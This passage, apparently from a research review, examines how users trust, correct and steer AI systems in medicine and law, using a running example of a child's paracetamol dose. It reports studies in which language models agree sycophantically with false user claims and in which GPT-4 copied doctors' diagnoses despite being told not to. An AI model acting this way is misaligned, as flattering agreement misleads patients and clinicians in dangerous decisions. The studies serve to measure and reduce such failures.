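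Memories can make a model more likely to agree inappropriately even when they don't mention the topic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The effect was also smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The researchers call this a stress test, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in real products.

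Jain and colleagues tested models with memory profiles drawn from real conversations that 38 people had with a chatbot over two weeks. When the models gave personal advice with these profiles, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

A model can even agree that a user told it something when its memory contains no record of it. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-level sycophancy. If the parent writes, "As I told you, Ella is allergic to penicillin", the model may agree even though its memory doesn't mention the allergy.

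### Too agreeable and too stubborn

These results seem to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that models often fail to use correct feedback. Part of the explanation is that their test hid the final answer, so the model had to work out the correction itself, while in the argument experiment the clinician named the diagnosis and the model only had to repeat it. A model could therefore accept a parent's wrong statement that Ella weighs 40 kg but fail to follow a correct instruction to recalculate the dose from her weight.

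How easily a model yields is separate from whether it yields for good reasons. GPT-4o yields to everyone and Qwen3 with reasoning yields to almost no one, but neither changes its answer much more often for a right argument than for a wrong one. Training a model only to agree less may therefore make it yield rarely without making it better at telling right arguments from wrong ones, a risk described in the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026).

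A better measure would separate the effect of a claim's content from the effect of the user having made it. *BASIL* (2025) compares how much a model changes its estimate when the user makes a claim with how much it should change given the model's own earlier probabilities. Any change beyond that counts as sycophancy. Researchers can use this method even when nobody knows the right answer.

Developers can also train models both to resist pressure and to stay faithful to the evidence in front of them. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded models separately for each, among other things. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on one kind of question in an outside test. Such training may not go against users' preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred the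 more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was appropriate.

Even a model that responds only to evidence depends on the user to report it correctly. If Ella's parent misreads the scale and types 19 kg instead of 16, nothing prompts the model to check the figure, because it is plausible for a four-year-old. The model will then calculate the dose from the wrong weight.

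## Does control make users' trust match the system's accuracy?

Over the past few months, Ella's parent has corrected a chatbot about Ella's dose, her weight and an allergy she doesn't have. The parent might now trust the chatbot more, because they can fix its mistakes, or less, because it made so many. Experiments with simpler systems have produced both reactions. Neither would show that the parent has become better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

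### A little control makes people accept a flawed algorithm

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it does better than they do. This is called algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether control reduces it.

In their first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real school students to predict the student's percentile on a maths test. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus. Participants knew that a statistical model was available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most of them had to choose in advance between the model and their own predictions, and the researchers varied how much they could change the model's predictions if they chose it. (A further group saw the model's predictions and could use them as freely as they liked.) A second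 study, with 816 people, tested tighter limits:

| Study | Changes allowed to the model's predictions | People who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| First | Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| Second | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

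A change of two percentiles does little to correct an average error of 17.5 percentiles, so people seem to want some control whether or not it is enough to fix the mistakes. Those who could make changes also earned more, because they used the model more and it predicted better than they did.

In a third study, 818 people made ten predictions using a method the researchers assigned, then chose a method for ten more. People who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied with the process and afterwards had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. But the people who could not adjust the model had made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how large their own errors were, which may have made them overconfident.

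Control led people to rely more on a model that was worth relying on, but they showed little sign of knowing which predictions to change. If they had known, their adjustments should have made the predictions more accurate. In the first round, however, people who could adjust the model freely made significantly larger errors than people who had to accept its predictions. In the second round, people who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 18.2 for those who left it alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

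### Correcting mistakes draws attention to them

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found the opposite reaction. The researchers showed 153 people 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 images. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each image were right, and about half also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this half that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated.

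People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Both effects were fairly small, with a generalised eta squared of 0.049 for trust and 0.035 for estimated accuracy. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for.

The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Participants clearly noticed these changes, which had no significant effect on trust. Equal trust is reasonable if participants were judging the whole session, since everyone saw 18 mistakes. Equal trust makes less sense as a guide to future use, because a system that now gets 90% right deserves more trust than one that gets 70%.

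Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting mistakes makes them more memorable. Redrawing a box takes more time and effort than confirming that an image is correct. Ella's parent may likewise remember the evening they spent correcting a dose better than twenty good answers that needed no work.

### Why topic words might differ from faces

The original experiment couldn't separate the effect of drawing boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning. The same team separated the two effects in the first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. The other two used a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced its choice. In all three, the system's accuracy stayed at 80%, whatever feedback people gave.

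| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Task | Faces in images | Topics of passages | Same, with the order varied |
| Feedback compared | Judging the boxes, or also correcting them | None, correcting the topic, or also changing the five words | Same as Experiment 2 |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
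| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy over time | Fell (effect size 0.022) | Rose (0.166) | Rose (0.045) |

The paper's abstract says that correcting objective mistakes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither drop was significant in Experiment 1. People who corrected boxes did think the system had changed more for the worse, and that difference was significant (effect size 0.037). Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference. But this was a weak test of whether believing it matters, because the people who were told agreed only slightly that the system used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7). Experiment 1 also isn't an independent replication of the 2020 study, because two of its four groups came from that study.

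The researchers attribute the difference between the image and text tasks to how subjective the feedback was. A face is either there or not, so redrawing a box corrects an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so changing the words may feel more like teaching the system their own judgment. If this explanation is right, Ella's parent would lose more trust by correcting a dose than by changing the tone of an answer.

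Several other differences could explain the results just as well. Some people in the text experiments rated the highlighted words but corrected only the topic. The topic has a right answer, yet their trust didn't drop significantly. Correcting it may have been quicker than redrawing a box. Participants also rated the highlighted words for every passage, so their extra effort wasn't limited to mistakes. And the highlighted words partly explained the program's choices, which the boxes did not.

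The study by Dietvorst and colleagues also fits the explanation poorly. The students' percentiles were facts, yet people thought better of a model they could adjust. But participants didn't know the right percentile when they made their changes, whereas anyone can see a misplaced box. Trust may therefore depend more on how visible mistakes are than on whether the feedback is subjective. To test this, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the other and the task the same.

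None of these systems was a language model. The boxes were made by hand, the text program was a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and neither system used anyone's corrections. Users also had to give feedback, whereas chatbot users can choose which mistakes to correct and often see at once whether the correction worked.

### What happens when a system ignores the user

Procedural justice research is about how the way a decision is made affects whether people see it as fair. Honeycutt and colleagues describe two such studies, by Korsgaard and colleagues (1995) and Van den Bos and colleagues (1996). People trusted a team leader or a decision process more when their views were taken into account, and less when they were asked for their views and then ignored.

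Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to gain trust in a face-detection system that improved after their corrections and lose trust in one that didn't. Instead, people who corrected boxes trusted the system less whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. But participants never saw the system openly reject a correction, because a box stayed fixed once they had redrawn it. A chatbot can repeat an answer after being told it is wrong, as the models in Jiang and colleagues' study often did.

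If the finding about ignored input applies to chatbots, such repetition should lower trust. That would be appropriate when the correction was right, but the same reaction would mislead a parent whose correction was wrong:

| Parent's correction | Model's response | Predicted effect on trust | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ("she is four") | Acts on it | Rises | Right |
| Right ("she is four") | Ignores it | Falls | Wrong |
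| Wrong ("she weighs 40 kg") | Acts on it | Rises | Wrong |
| Wrong ("she weighs 40 kg") | Ignores it | Falls | Right |

A model that accepts every correction, as GPT-4o nearly did in Lopez and colleagues' experiment, would gain trust in both the first and third rows. A model that resists false corrections might avoid losing trust by explaining why, for instance that 40 kg is very heavy for a four-year-old. The earlier studies found that people valued having their views considered, and an explanation shows that the model has at least used what the parent wrote.

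### More or less trust isn't calibration

To measure calibration, researchers have to compare how people treat right and wrong answers. Say a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. In the invented results below, a good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
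| No controls | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 | 76 |
| Controls make users suspicious of everything | 62 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 76 | 68 |
| Controls help users find mistakes | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 | 88 |
| Controls lead users to accept everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |

In the second and third rows, users accept the same number of answers, and a trust questionnaire might show the same drop for both. Only those in the third row have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, users make more good decisions than they would without controls, even though they no longer notice any mistakes. Something similar can happen in a study like Dietvorst's, where the model predicts better than most people, so simply using it more improves results.

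Asking people to estimate a system's accuracy, as Honeycutt and colleagues did, is better than asking only about trust because researchers can compare the estimate with the system's actual accuracy. But a person who correctly estimates 80% may still not know which 20% of the answers are wrong. RAIR and RSR come closer to measuring whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones because they score responses to good and bad advice separately.

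Studies of language models that users can steer often measure users' trust or confidence, but not whether it matches the system's accuracy. Participants were more confident in decisions they made with Hippo, and Xu and colleagues' participants trusted a chatbot more when they could use FENCE, but neither study tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which people could better check and steer an AI's data analysis when it split the work into subgoals and assumptions they could edit. This is closer to evidence of calibrated trust, because people find mistakes by checking, but it doesn't show that their trust matched the system's accuracy.

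Schröppel measured trust and people's judgements of right and wrong answers, but both groups could send the model corrections, so the main difference between them was the format of the reasoning. A direct test of control would randomly give some people controls and others none, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

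Cognitive forcing is a more direct attempt to reduce over-reliance. It makes people think before they can accept a system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three versions. In one, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

The task was to make a meal lower in carbohydrates by removing the ingredient that contained the most and choosing a substitute with a similar flavour. The researchers analysed results from 199 people. The AI was simulated and made a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time. For comparison, some people saw suggestions with explanations right away, and others had no AI at all. The results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove, were:

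| | No AI | Suggestions with explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but people with forcing still did worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because forcing made people reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of questions, the overall figures in the table imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and the loss of about five points could be chance.

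If $w$ is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the estimated change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$19w - 5(1-w) = 24w - 5$$

Forcing raises accuracy only when more than about 21% of the suggestions are wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a system that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about four points. It could still be worthwhile for Ella's dose, where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than spending a few minutes doubting a right one.

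Forcing helped less with the full task, which included choosing the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, only 9% of full answers were correct with forcing, compared with 3% with explanations and 18% with no AI. Over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the drop wasn't significant. People may need some knowledge for forcing to help, and they found it hard to choose the substitute even without an AI. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the results don't show that answering first works better than waiting.

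### The cost in preference

People rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5) than with explanations (2.64). They also liked it slightly less with forcing, but this difference was significant only among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy mental effort. In that group, the preference rating fell from 3.75 with explanations to 3.44 with forcing, and trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56.

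The same people also benefited most clearly, as their over-reliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57%. Among people with a low need for cognition, it fell from 50% to 37%, but neither this drop nor the change in their ratings of the system was significant. Forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people least inclined to check an answer.

In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca, the study's lead author, says that participants disliked the interventions. Riva, another researcher quoted in the article, expects professionals in healthcare and law to tolerate them better than ordinary consumers, who tend to abandon demanding products. But ordinary consumers, such as parents using a chatbot, can have questions as serious as a doctor's.

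### Forcing people to question a plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing with a language model. They gave 214 people writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. One group reviewed the work without forcing. The other groups first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, consider what would happen if an important step changed, or do both.

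For Ella's question, the first kind of exercise might have the parent identify what the step "find the maximum dose" assumes. The parent could spot the mistake from the option "the patient is an adult" without knowing any doses. But in the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions, so users might miss any that it left out.

The researchers counted over-reliance on the faulty plans separately from under-reliance on the sound ones, as a test of calibration should. Both rates were lowest with the assumptions exercise. Over-reliance was significantly lower than with the "what if" exercise, but not significantly lower than with no exercise. The abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the comparison with no exercise supports.

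A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret. As printed, it shows that the assumptions exercise made people less accurate than no exercise. But compared with the raw results, it also reverses the order of the other groups and shows people doing better on the faulty plans instead of worse. The researchers may have accidentally modelled mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, the exercise did improve accuracy, though this comparison wasn't corrected for multiple testing.

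Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance, so their ratings are a poor guide to what works. Everyone saw the same fixed plans and drafts, which their written feedback didn't change. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice mistakes in a plan, but it can't show whether being able to edit the plan helps.

Other results are discouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study as evidence that forcing may even worsen automation bias. To protect against language models' made-up statements, that study asked people to read the material first, highlight parts of it or form their own view.

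When users answer first in a chat, the chatbot may repeat the guess they type. The meal experiment didn't have this risk, because the AI's suggestion was the same whatever people had chosen. Ella's parent should therefore write their guess down where the model can't see it and compare it with the answer afterwards. For the paracetamol question, the parent has no dose to write down, but could still note in advance that a four-year-old should get much less than an adult. That is enough to make "one gram" look suspicious to anyone who knows the adult dose.

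## What has been found in medicine?

A doctor who read "up to one gram" for a four-year-old would probably reject it at once. Doctors know enough to check much of what an AI system tells them, so they should be better than Ella's parent at catching its mistakes and redirecting it. Most trials with doctors test only whether they catch mistakes. Researchers show doctors an AI's answer, sometimes with its sources, and measure whether the doctors' own answers get better or worse.

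### CORA: sources that doctors could read

In CORA, the dermatology assistant from Chanda and colleagues, one model plans which collections to search and may split the question into two or three smaller ones. It fetches the 50 closest documents and, if they aren't sufficient, notes what is missing and searches again. A reranker then passes the ten best passages to a second model, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

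In the test, 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a famous source couldn't sway anyone. The result was 736 decisions:

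| Doctor's first answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered the questions with CORA. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Some of the gain could come from reconsidering the questions, because no group did so without CORA. The retrieved documents may also have contributed less than the underlying model, Llama 4 Scout. Retrieval raised the model's own accuracy by only 1.4 points on the pool of questions from which the researchers drew the test.

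The two reliance ratios cover the cases where the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. In 171 decisions, the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right. The doctor switched in 110 of these, so RAIR is 64.3%. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. The doctor kept their original answer in 31 of these, so RSR is 64.6%.

CORA's accuracy alone can be calculated from the same counts. In the 521 cases where doctors were right at first, CORA was wrong in 48 and right in 473. It was also right in 171 cases where the doctors were wrong at first, for a total of 644 out of 736, or 87.5%. Doctors with CORA did worse than CORA alone, so they fell short of Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance. They also abandoned six correct answers that CORA agreed with, perhaps because something in the passages confused them.

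### When a citation seems to support the answer

The overall ratios conceal a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that didn't:

| Disagreement | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor at first wrong: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor at first right: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

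A citation that seemed to support the advice made doctors more likely to accept good advice. When the advice was bad, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Doctors can reasonably give weight to a supportive citation. On 192 questions that three doctors each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors found at least one citation supportive, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But these percentages imply that 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers also had such a citation, so a doctor who trusts supported answers will usually be right but will miss nearly half of the errors.

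Doctors kept their own answers in 92.0% of cases, but this was also less sound than it looks, because CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where no citation seemed supportive. By resisting CORA, doctors preserved 23 correct answers and kept 33 wrong ones. Apparent support strongly affected whether they changed their minds, but they were only moderately good at telling when they should.

Chanda and colleagues call this grounding miscalibration, meaning that an answer looks well supported whether or not it is correct. They argue that citing a passage about the right disease that lacks the deciding fact may be more dangerous than citing nothing. Their claim that no source could have supported a wrong answer is too strong, because Ella's adult leaflet does support a dose of one gram, but for a different patient. A doctor has to check both that a source supports the answer and that it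 applies to the patient.

The researchers didn't randomise how supportive the citations seemed. Doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated them more generously. The comparison for wrong advice also rests on only 23 and 25 decisions. The data are compatible with 17% to 53% of doctors resisting the advice when a citation seemed supportive, and 79% to 100% when none did. To test whether apparent support causes doctors to give in, researchers would have to randomly attach good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers.

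Doctors could inspect CORA's sources but couldn't redirect its search. They saw only the answer and the cited passages, not CORA's note about what is missing, which would be a natural place for a doctor to intervene.

### Errors planted on purpose

CORA's mistakes were its own, so the questions it got wrong may have been unusual in other ways. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that avoids this problem. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources, but didn't have to. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the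 recommendations for three of the cases:

| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the advice was probably larger.

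This experiment is better evidence than CORA's counts that bad advice causes bad decisions, because the planted errors were the only intended difference between the groups. Bad advice still misled doctors who had 20 hours of training, but we can't tell whether the training helped, since every participant had it. No group worked without AI, so we also can't tell whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

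A later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a possible remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

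A traffic-light signal shows doctors which cases to doubt, whereas cognitive forcing makes them slow down on every case. The signal works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. Those models may spot an error that researchers planted more easily than one that language models tend to make. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

Doctors' impressions of a model may not improve as much as its benchmark results. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 37 doctors rate case analyses written by language models and by other doctors. The doctors rated models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but each further gain in the scores raised the ratings less. The doctors may have been right, since a higher examination score may add little to the quality of a case analysis.

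### Does it matter who answers first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), doctors could also question the AI. The researchers wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse a case, compare its assessment with the doctor's, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

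The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second, so that group's improvement includes any benefit from reconsidering their answers. The AI's score on its own is listed as 87% in one part of the paper and 90% in another, and it did not differ significantly from the scores of the doctors with AI.

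The three-point gap between doctors who saw the AI first and those who saw it second could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. This seems to contradict the advice to form a view before asking a model.

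One explanation is that the second group's AI had already read the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI was supposed to list its diagnoses independently, and the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's input. Its list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. The 3% is surprisingly low, because those doctors had seen the AI's list before writing their own. Lopez and colleagues found the same copying with simulated clinicians.

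The order therefore changed both whether the doctor had committed to an answer and whether the AI had seen it. A third group that answered first and gave the AI only the case would have kept the two opinions independent. A few doctors did this by accident when they forgot to paste in their answers, but there were too few to analyse separately.

When the AI gave its recommendations after the doctors had assessed the case, it raised their scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. Nearly all participants in both groups said that seeing the recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so their confidence was no guide to which cases had got worse.

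Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design, partly because an earlier trial found no improvement when doctors used ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. In that trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The collaborative design may well have helped, but doctors were not randomly assigned between the two trials. In the earlier trial, 32% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience could explain some of the difference.

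### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In a real consultation, doctors have to ask for the relevant facts, which written cases supply in full. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid each held spoken consultations with 20 simulated patients played by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor also had an AI assistant, a RAG system that listened to the conversation, searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform.

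The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. For the first diagnosis alone, the figures were 57% and 47.8%, a difference that could be chance. Doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, so the comparison probably overstates what it would add to normal practice. (The assistant's maker, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations.)

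The researchers also recorded what the assistant would have suggested when it was switched off. This matters because doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations. Without this comparison, all 29 might have looked like over-reliance. But doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestion still matched it in 19 of 47:

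| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor agreed after seeing it | Doctor agreed without seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |

(The totals in the first row assume that the suggestion was right in every consultation where the researchers didn't count it as wrong.)

For wrong suggestions, the adjusted difference was 17.0 points (p = 0.09), which is a possible sign of over-reliance but not proof. Comparing both rows is more informative, because seeing a suggestion moved doctors towards it about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. They did better overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong, and there is little sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

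Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant helped most with hard cases. It raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. They rightly treat this finding as exploratory. They called a case hard if doctors had done badly on it without the assistant, which they judged from only about three consultations per case. If those doctors did badly by chance, the assistant would seem to help even if it had no effect.

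### Who could change what the AI worked from?

The trials gave doctors different amounts of control:

| Study | What doctors could do | Could they change the AI's input? |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Read and rate the cited passages, then revise their own answer | No |
| Trial with planted errors | Consult or ignore the recommendations, and use other resources | The trial didn't test this |
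| Everett and colleagues | Question and challenge the AI, then revise their own answer | Yes, by sending messages |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Read, ignore or override the suggestions | Indirectly, by what they asked the patient |

The results of the trial with planted errors are only about how doctors respond to advice. CORA's results are about this too, but they also matter for any system that lets doctors control its sources, because a doctor who misjudges a passage could remove the wrong one.

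The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest to steering. One doctor pointed out that the AI had wrongly described a patient as having a fever, since the temperature in the case was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The AI agreed and revised its interpretation of the symptoms. Multi-turn feedback changed the AI's reasoning in this case, but the researchers didn't measure how often such corrections succeeded or whether they improved the final diagnosis. Many doctors also gave no such feedback. A third of those who saw the AI second sent nothing beyond the required input, though all of them still changed an answer after reading its analysis.

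In that trial, the clearest measured effect of doctors' input was that the AI copied their diagnoses. This was unintended, and it made the AI's second opinion less valuable to them.

In Madrid, doctors influenced the assistant's search through their conversation with the patient. If a doctor never asked about recent travel, the assistant might not look up tropical diseases. The assistant also suggested questions, and the patient's reply to one could change the next set of suggestions. The researchers randomised only whether the doctor saw the assistant, so the results don't show whether this feedback loop caused the improvement.

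In some radiology studies, doctors have more influence over the input. Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarises a 2026 study of chest imaging in which a model reasoned from text that the radiologists had written. The radiologists' accuracy improved, especially among trainees. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes another study, in which GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases working from radiologists' descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right in 27% working from the images themselves. The models differed as well as the input, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the descriptions. By writing a description, doctors shape what the model reasons from, but they do so before there is any output to correct.

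*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw a single diagnosis or a ranked list of five. The researchers left the model's errors in, so the benefit didn't depend on perfect reasoning. The study compared ways of presenting the model's advice, so it doesn't show whether letting radiologists edit the steps would help more, less or not at all.

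None of these studies reports letting doctors edit a search query, remove a retrieved passage or rewrite a line of the model's reasoning. The same is true of the nine core studies in Sánchez's (2026) review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, which range from breast screening to the diagnosis of written cases.

### Would more control help?

Whether doctors should intervene more depends partly on whether their interventions improve on the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, though results varied widely between studies. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors, it also outperforms doctors working with AI, so a doctor's oversight could make care worse.

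CORA's results fit that argument, since the doctors would have scored about five points higher by always accepting its answer. But the test favoured CORA. The researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set. This excluded the questions where a doctor who knew where to look might have helped most. The written questions also gave CORA and the doctor the same facts. With a real patient, the doctor may have information the system lacks, such as that Ella's rash was really her cousin's, and a system that accepts corrections could use it.

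## What has been found in law?

The adult leaflet in Ella's case was a genuine document that didn't apply to her. Lawyers risk the same mistake whenever they cite an authority (a court decision, statute or rule). *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation isn't enough to make a legal claim reliable. The authority also has to apply to the relevant place, date and court, and it has to support the lawyer's claim.

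### Real citations that mislead

| Problem | The tool's answer | What is wrong with it | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't hold what the answer claims | *Robers v. United States* established that a lender who takes over the property behind a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan | The Supreme Court held the opposite | Opening the decision |
| A later court overruled the case | Police may search a car for identity documents without a warrant, under a California case called *Arturo D.* | The answer cites *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* | Checking how later courts treated *Arturo D.* |
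| The case comes from the wrong jurisdiction | Employers in Ohio may have to help a disabled employee travel to work, because a federal appeals court in New York said so | That court's decisions don't bind courts in Ohio | Restricting the search to the Supreme Court and the appeals court that covers Ohio |

The first two answers are real and come from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Lexis+ AI. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected them for *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial research tools. The third answer is invented, based on one of their questions.

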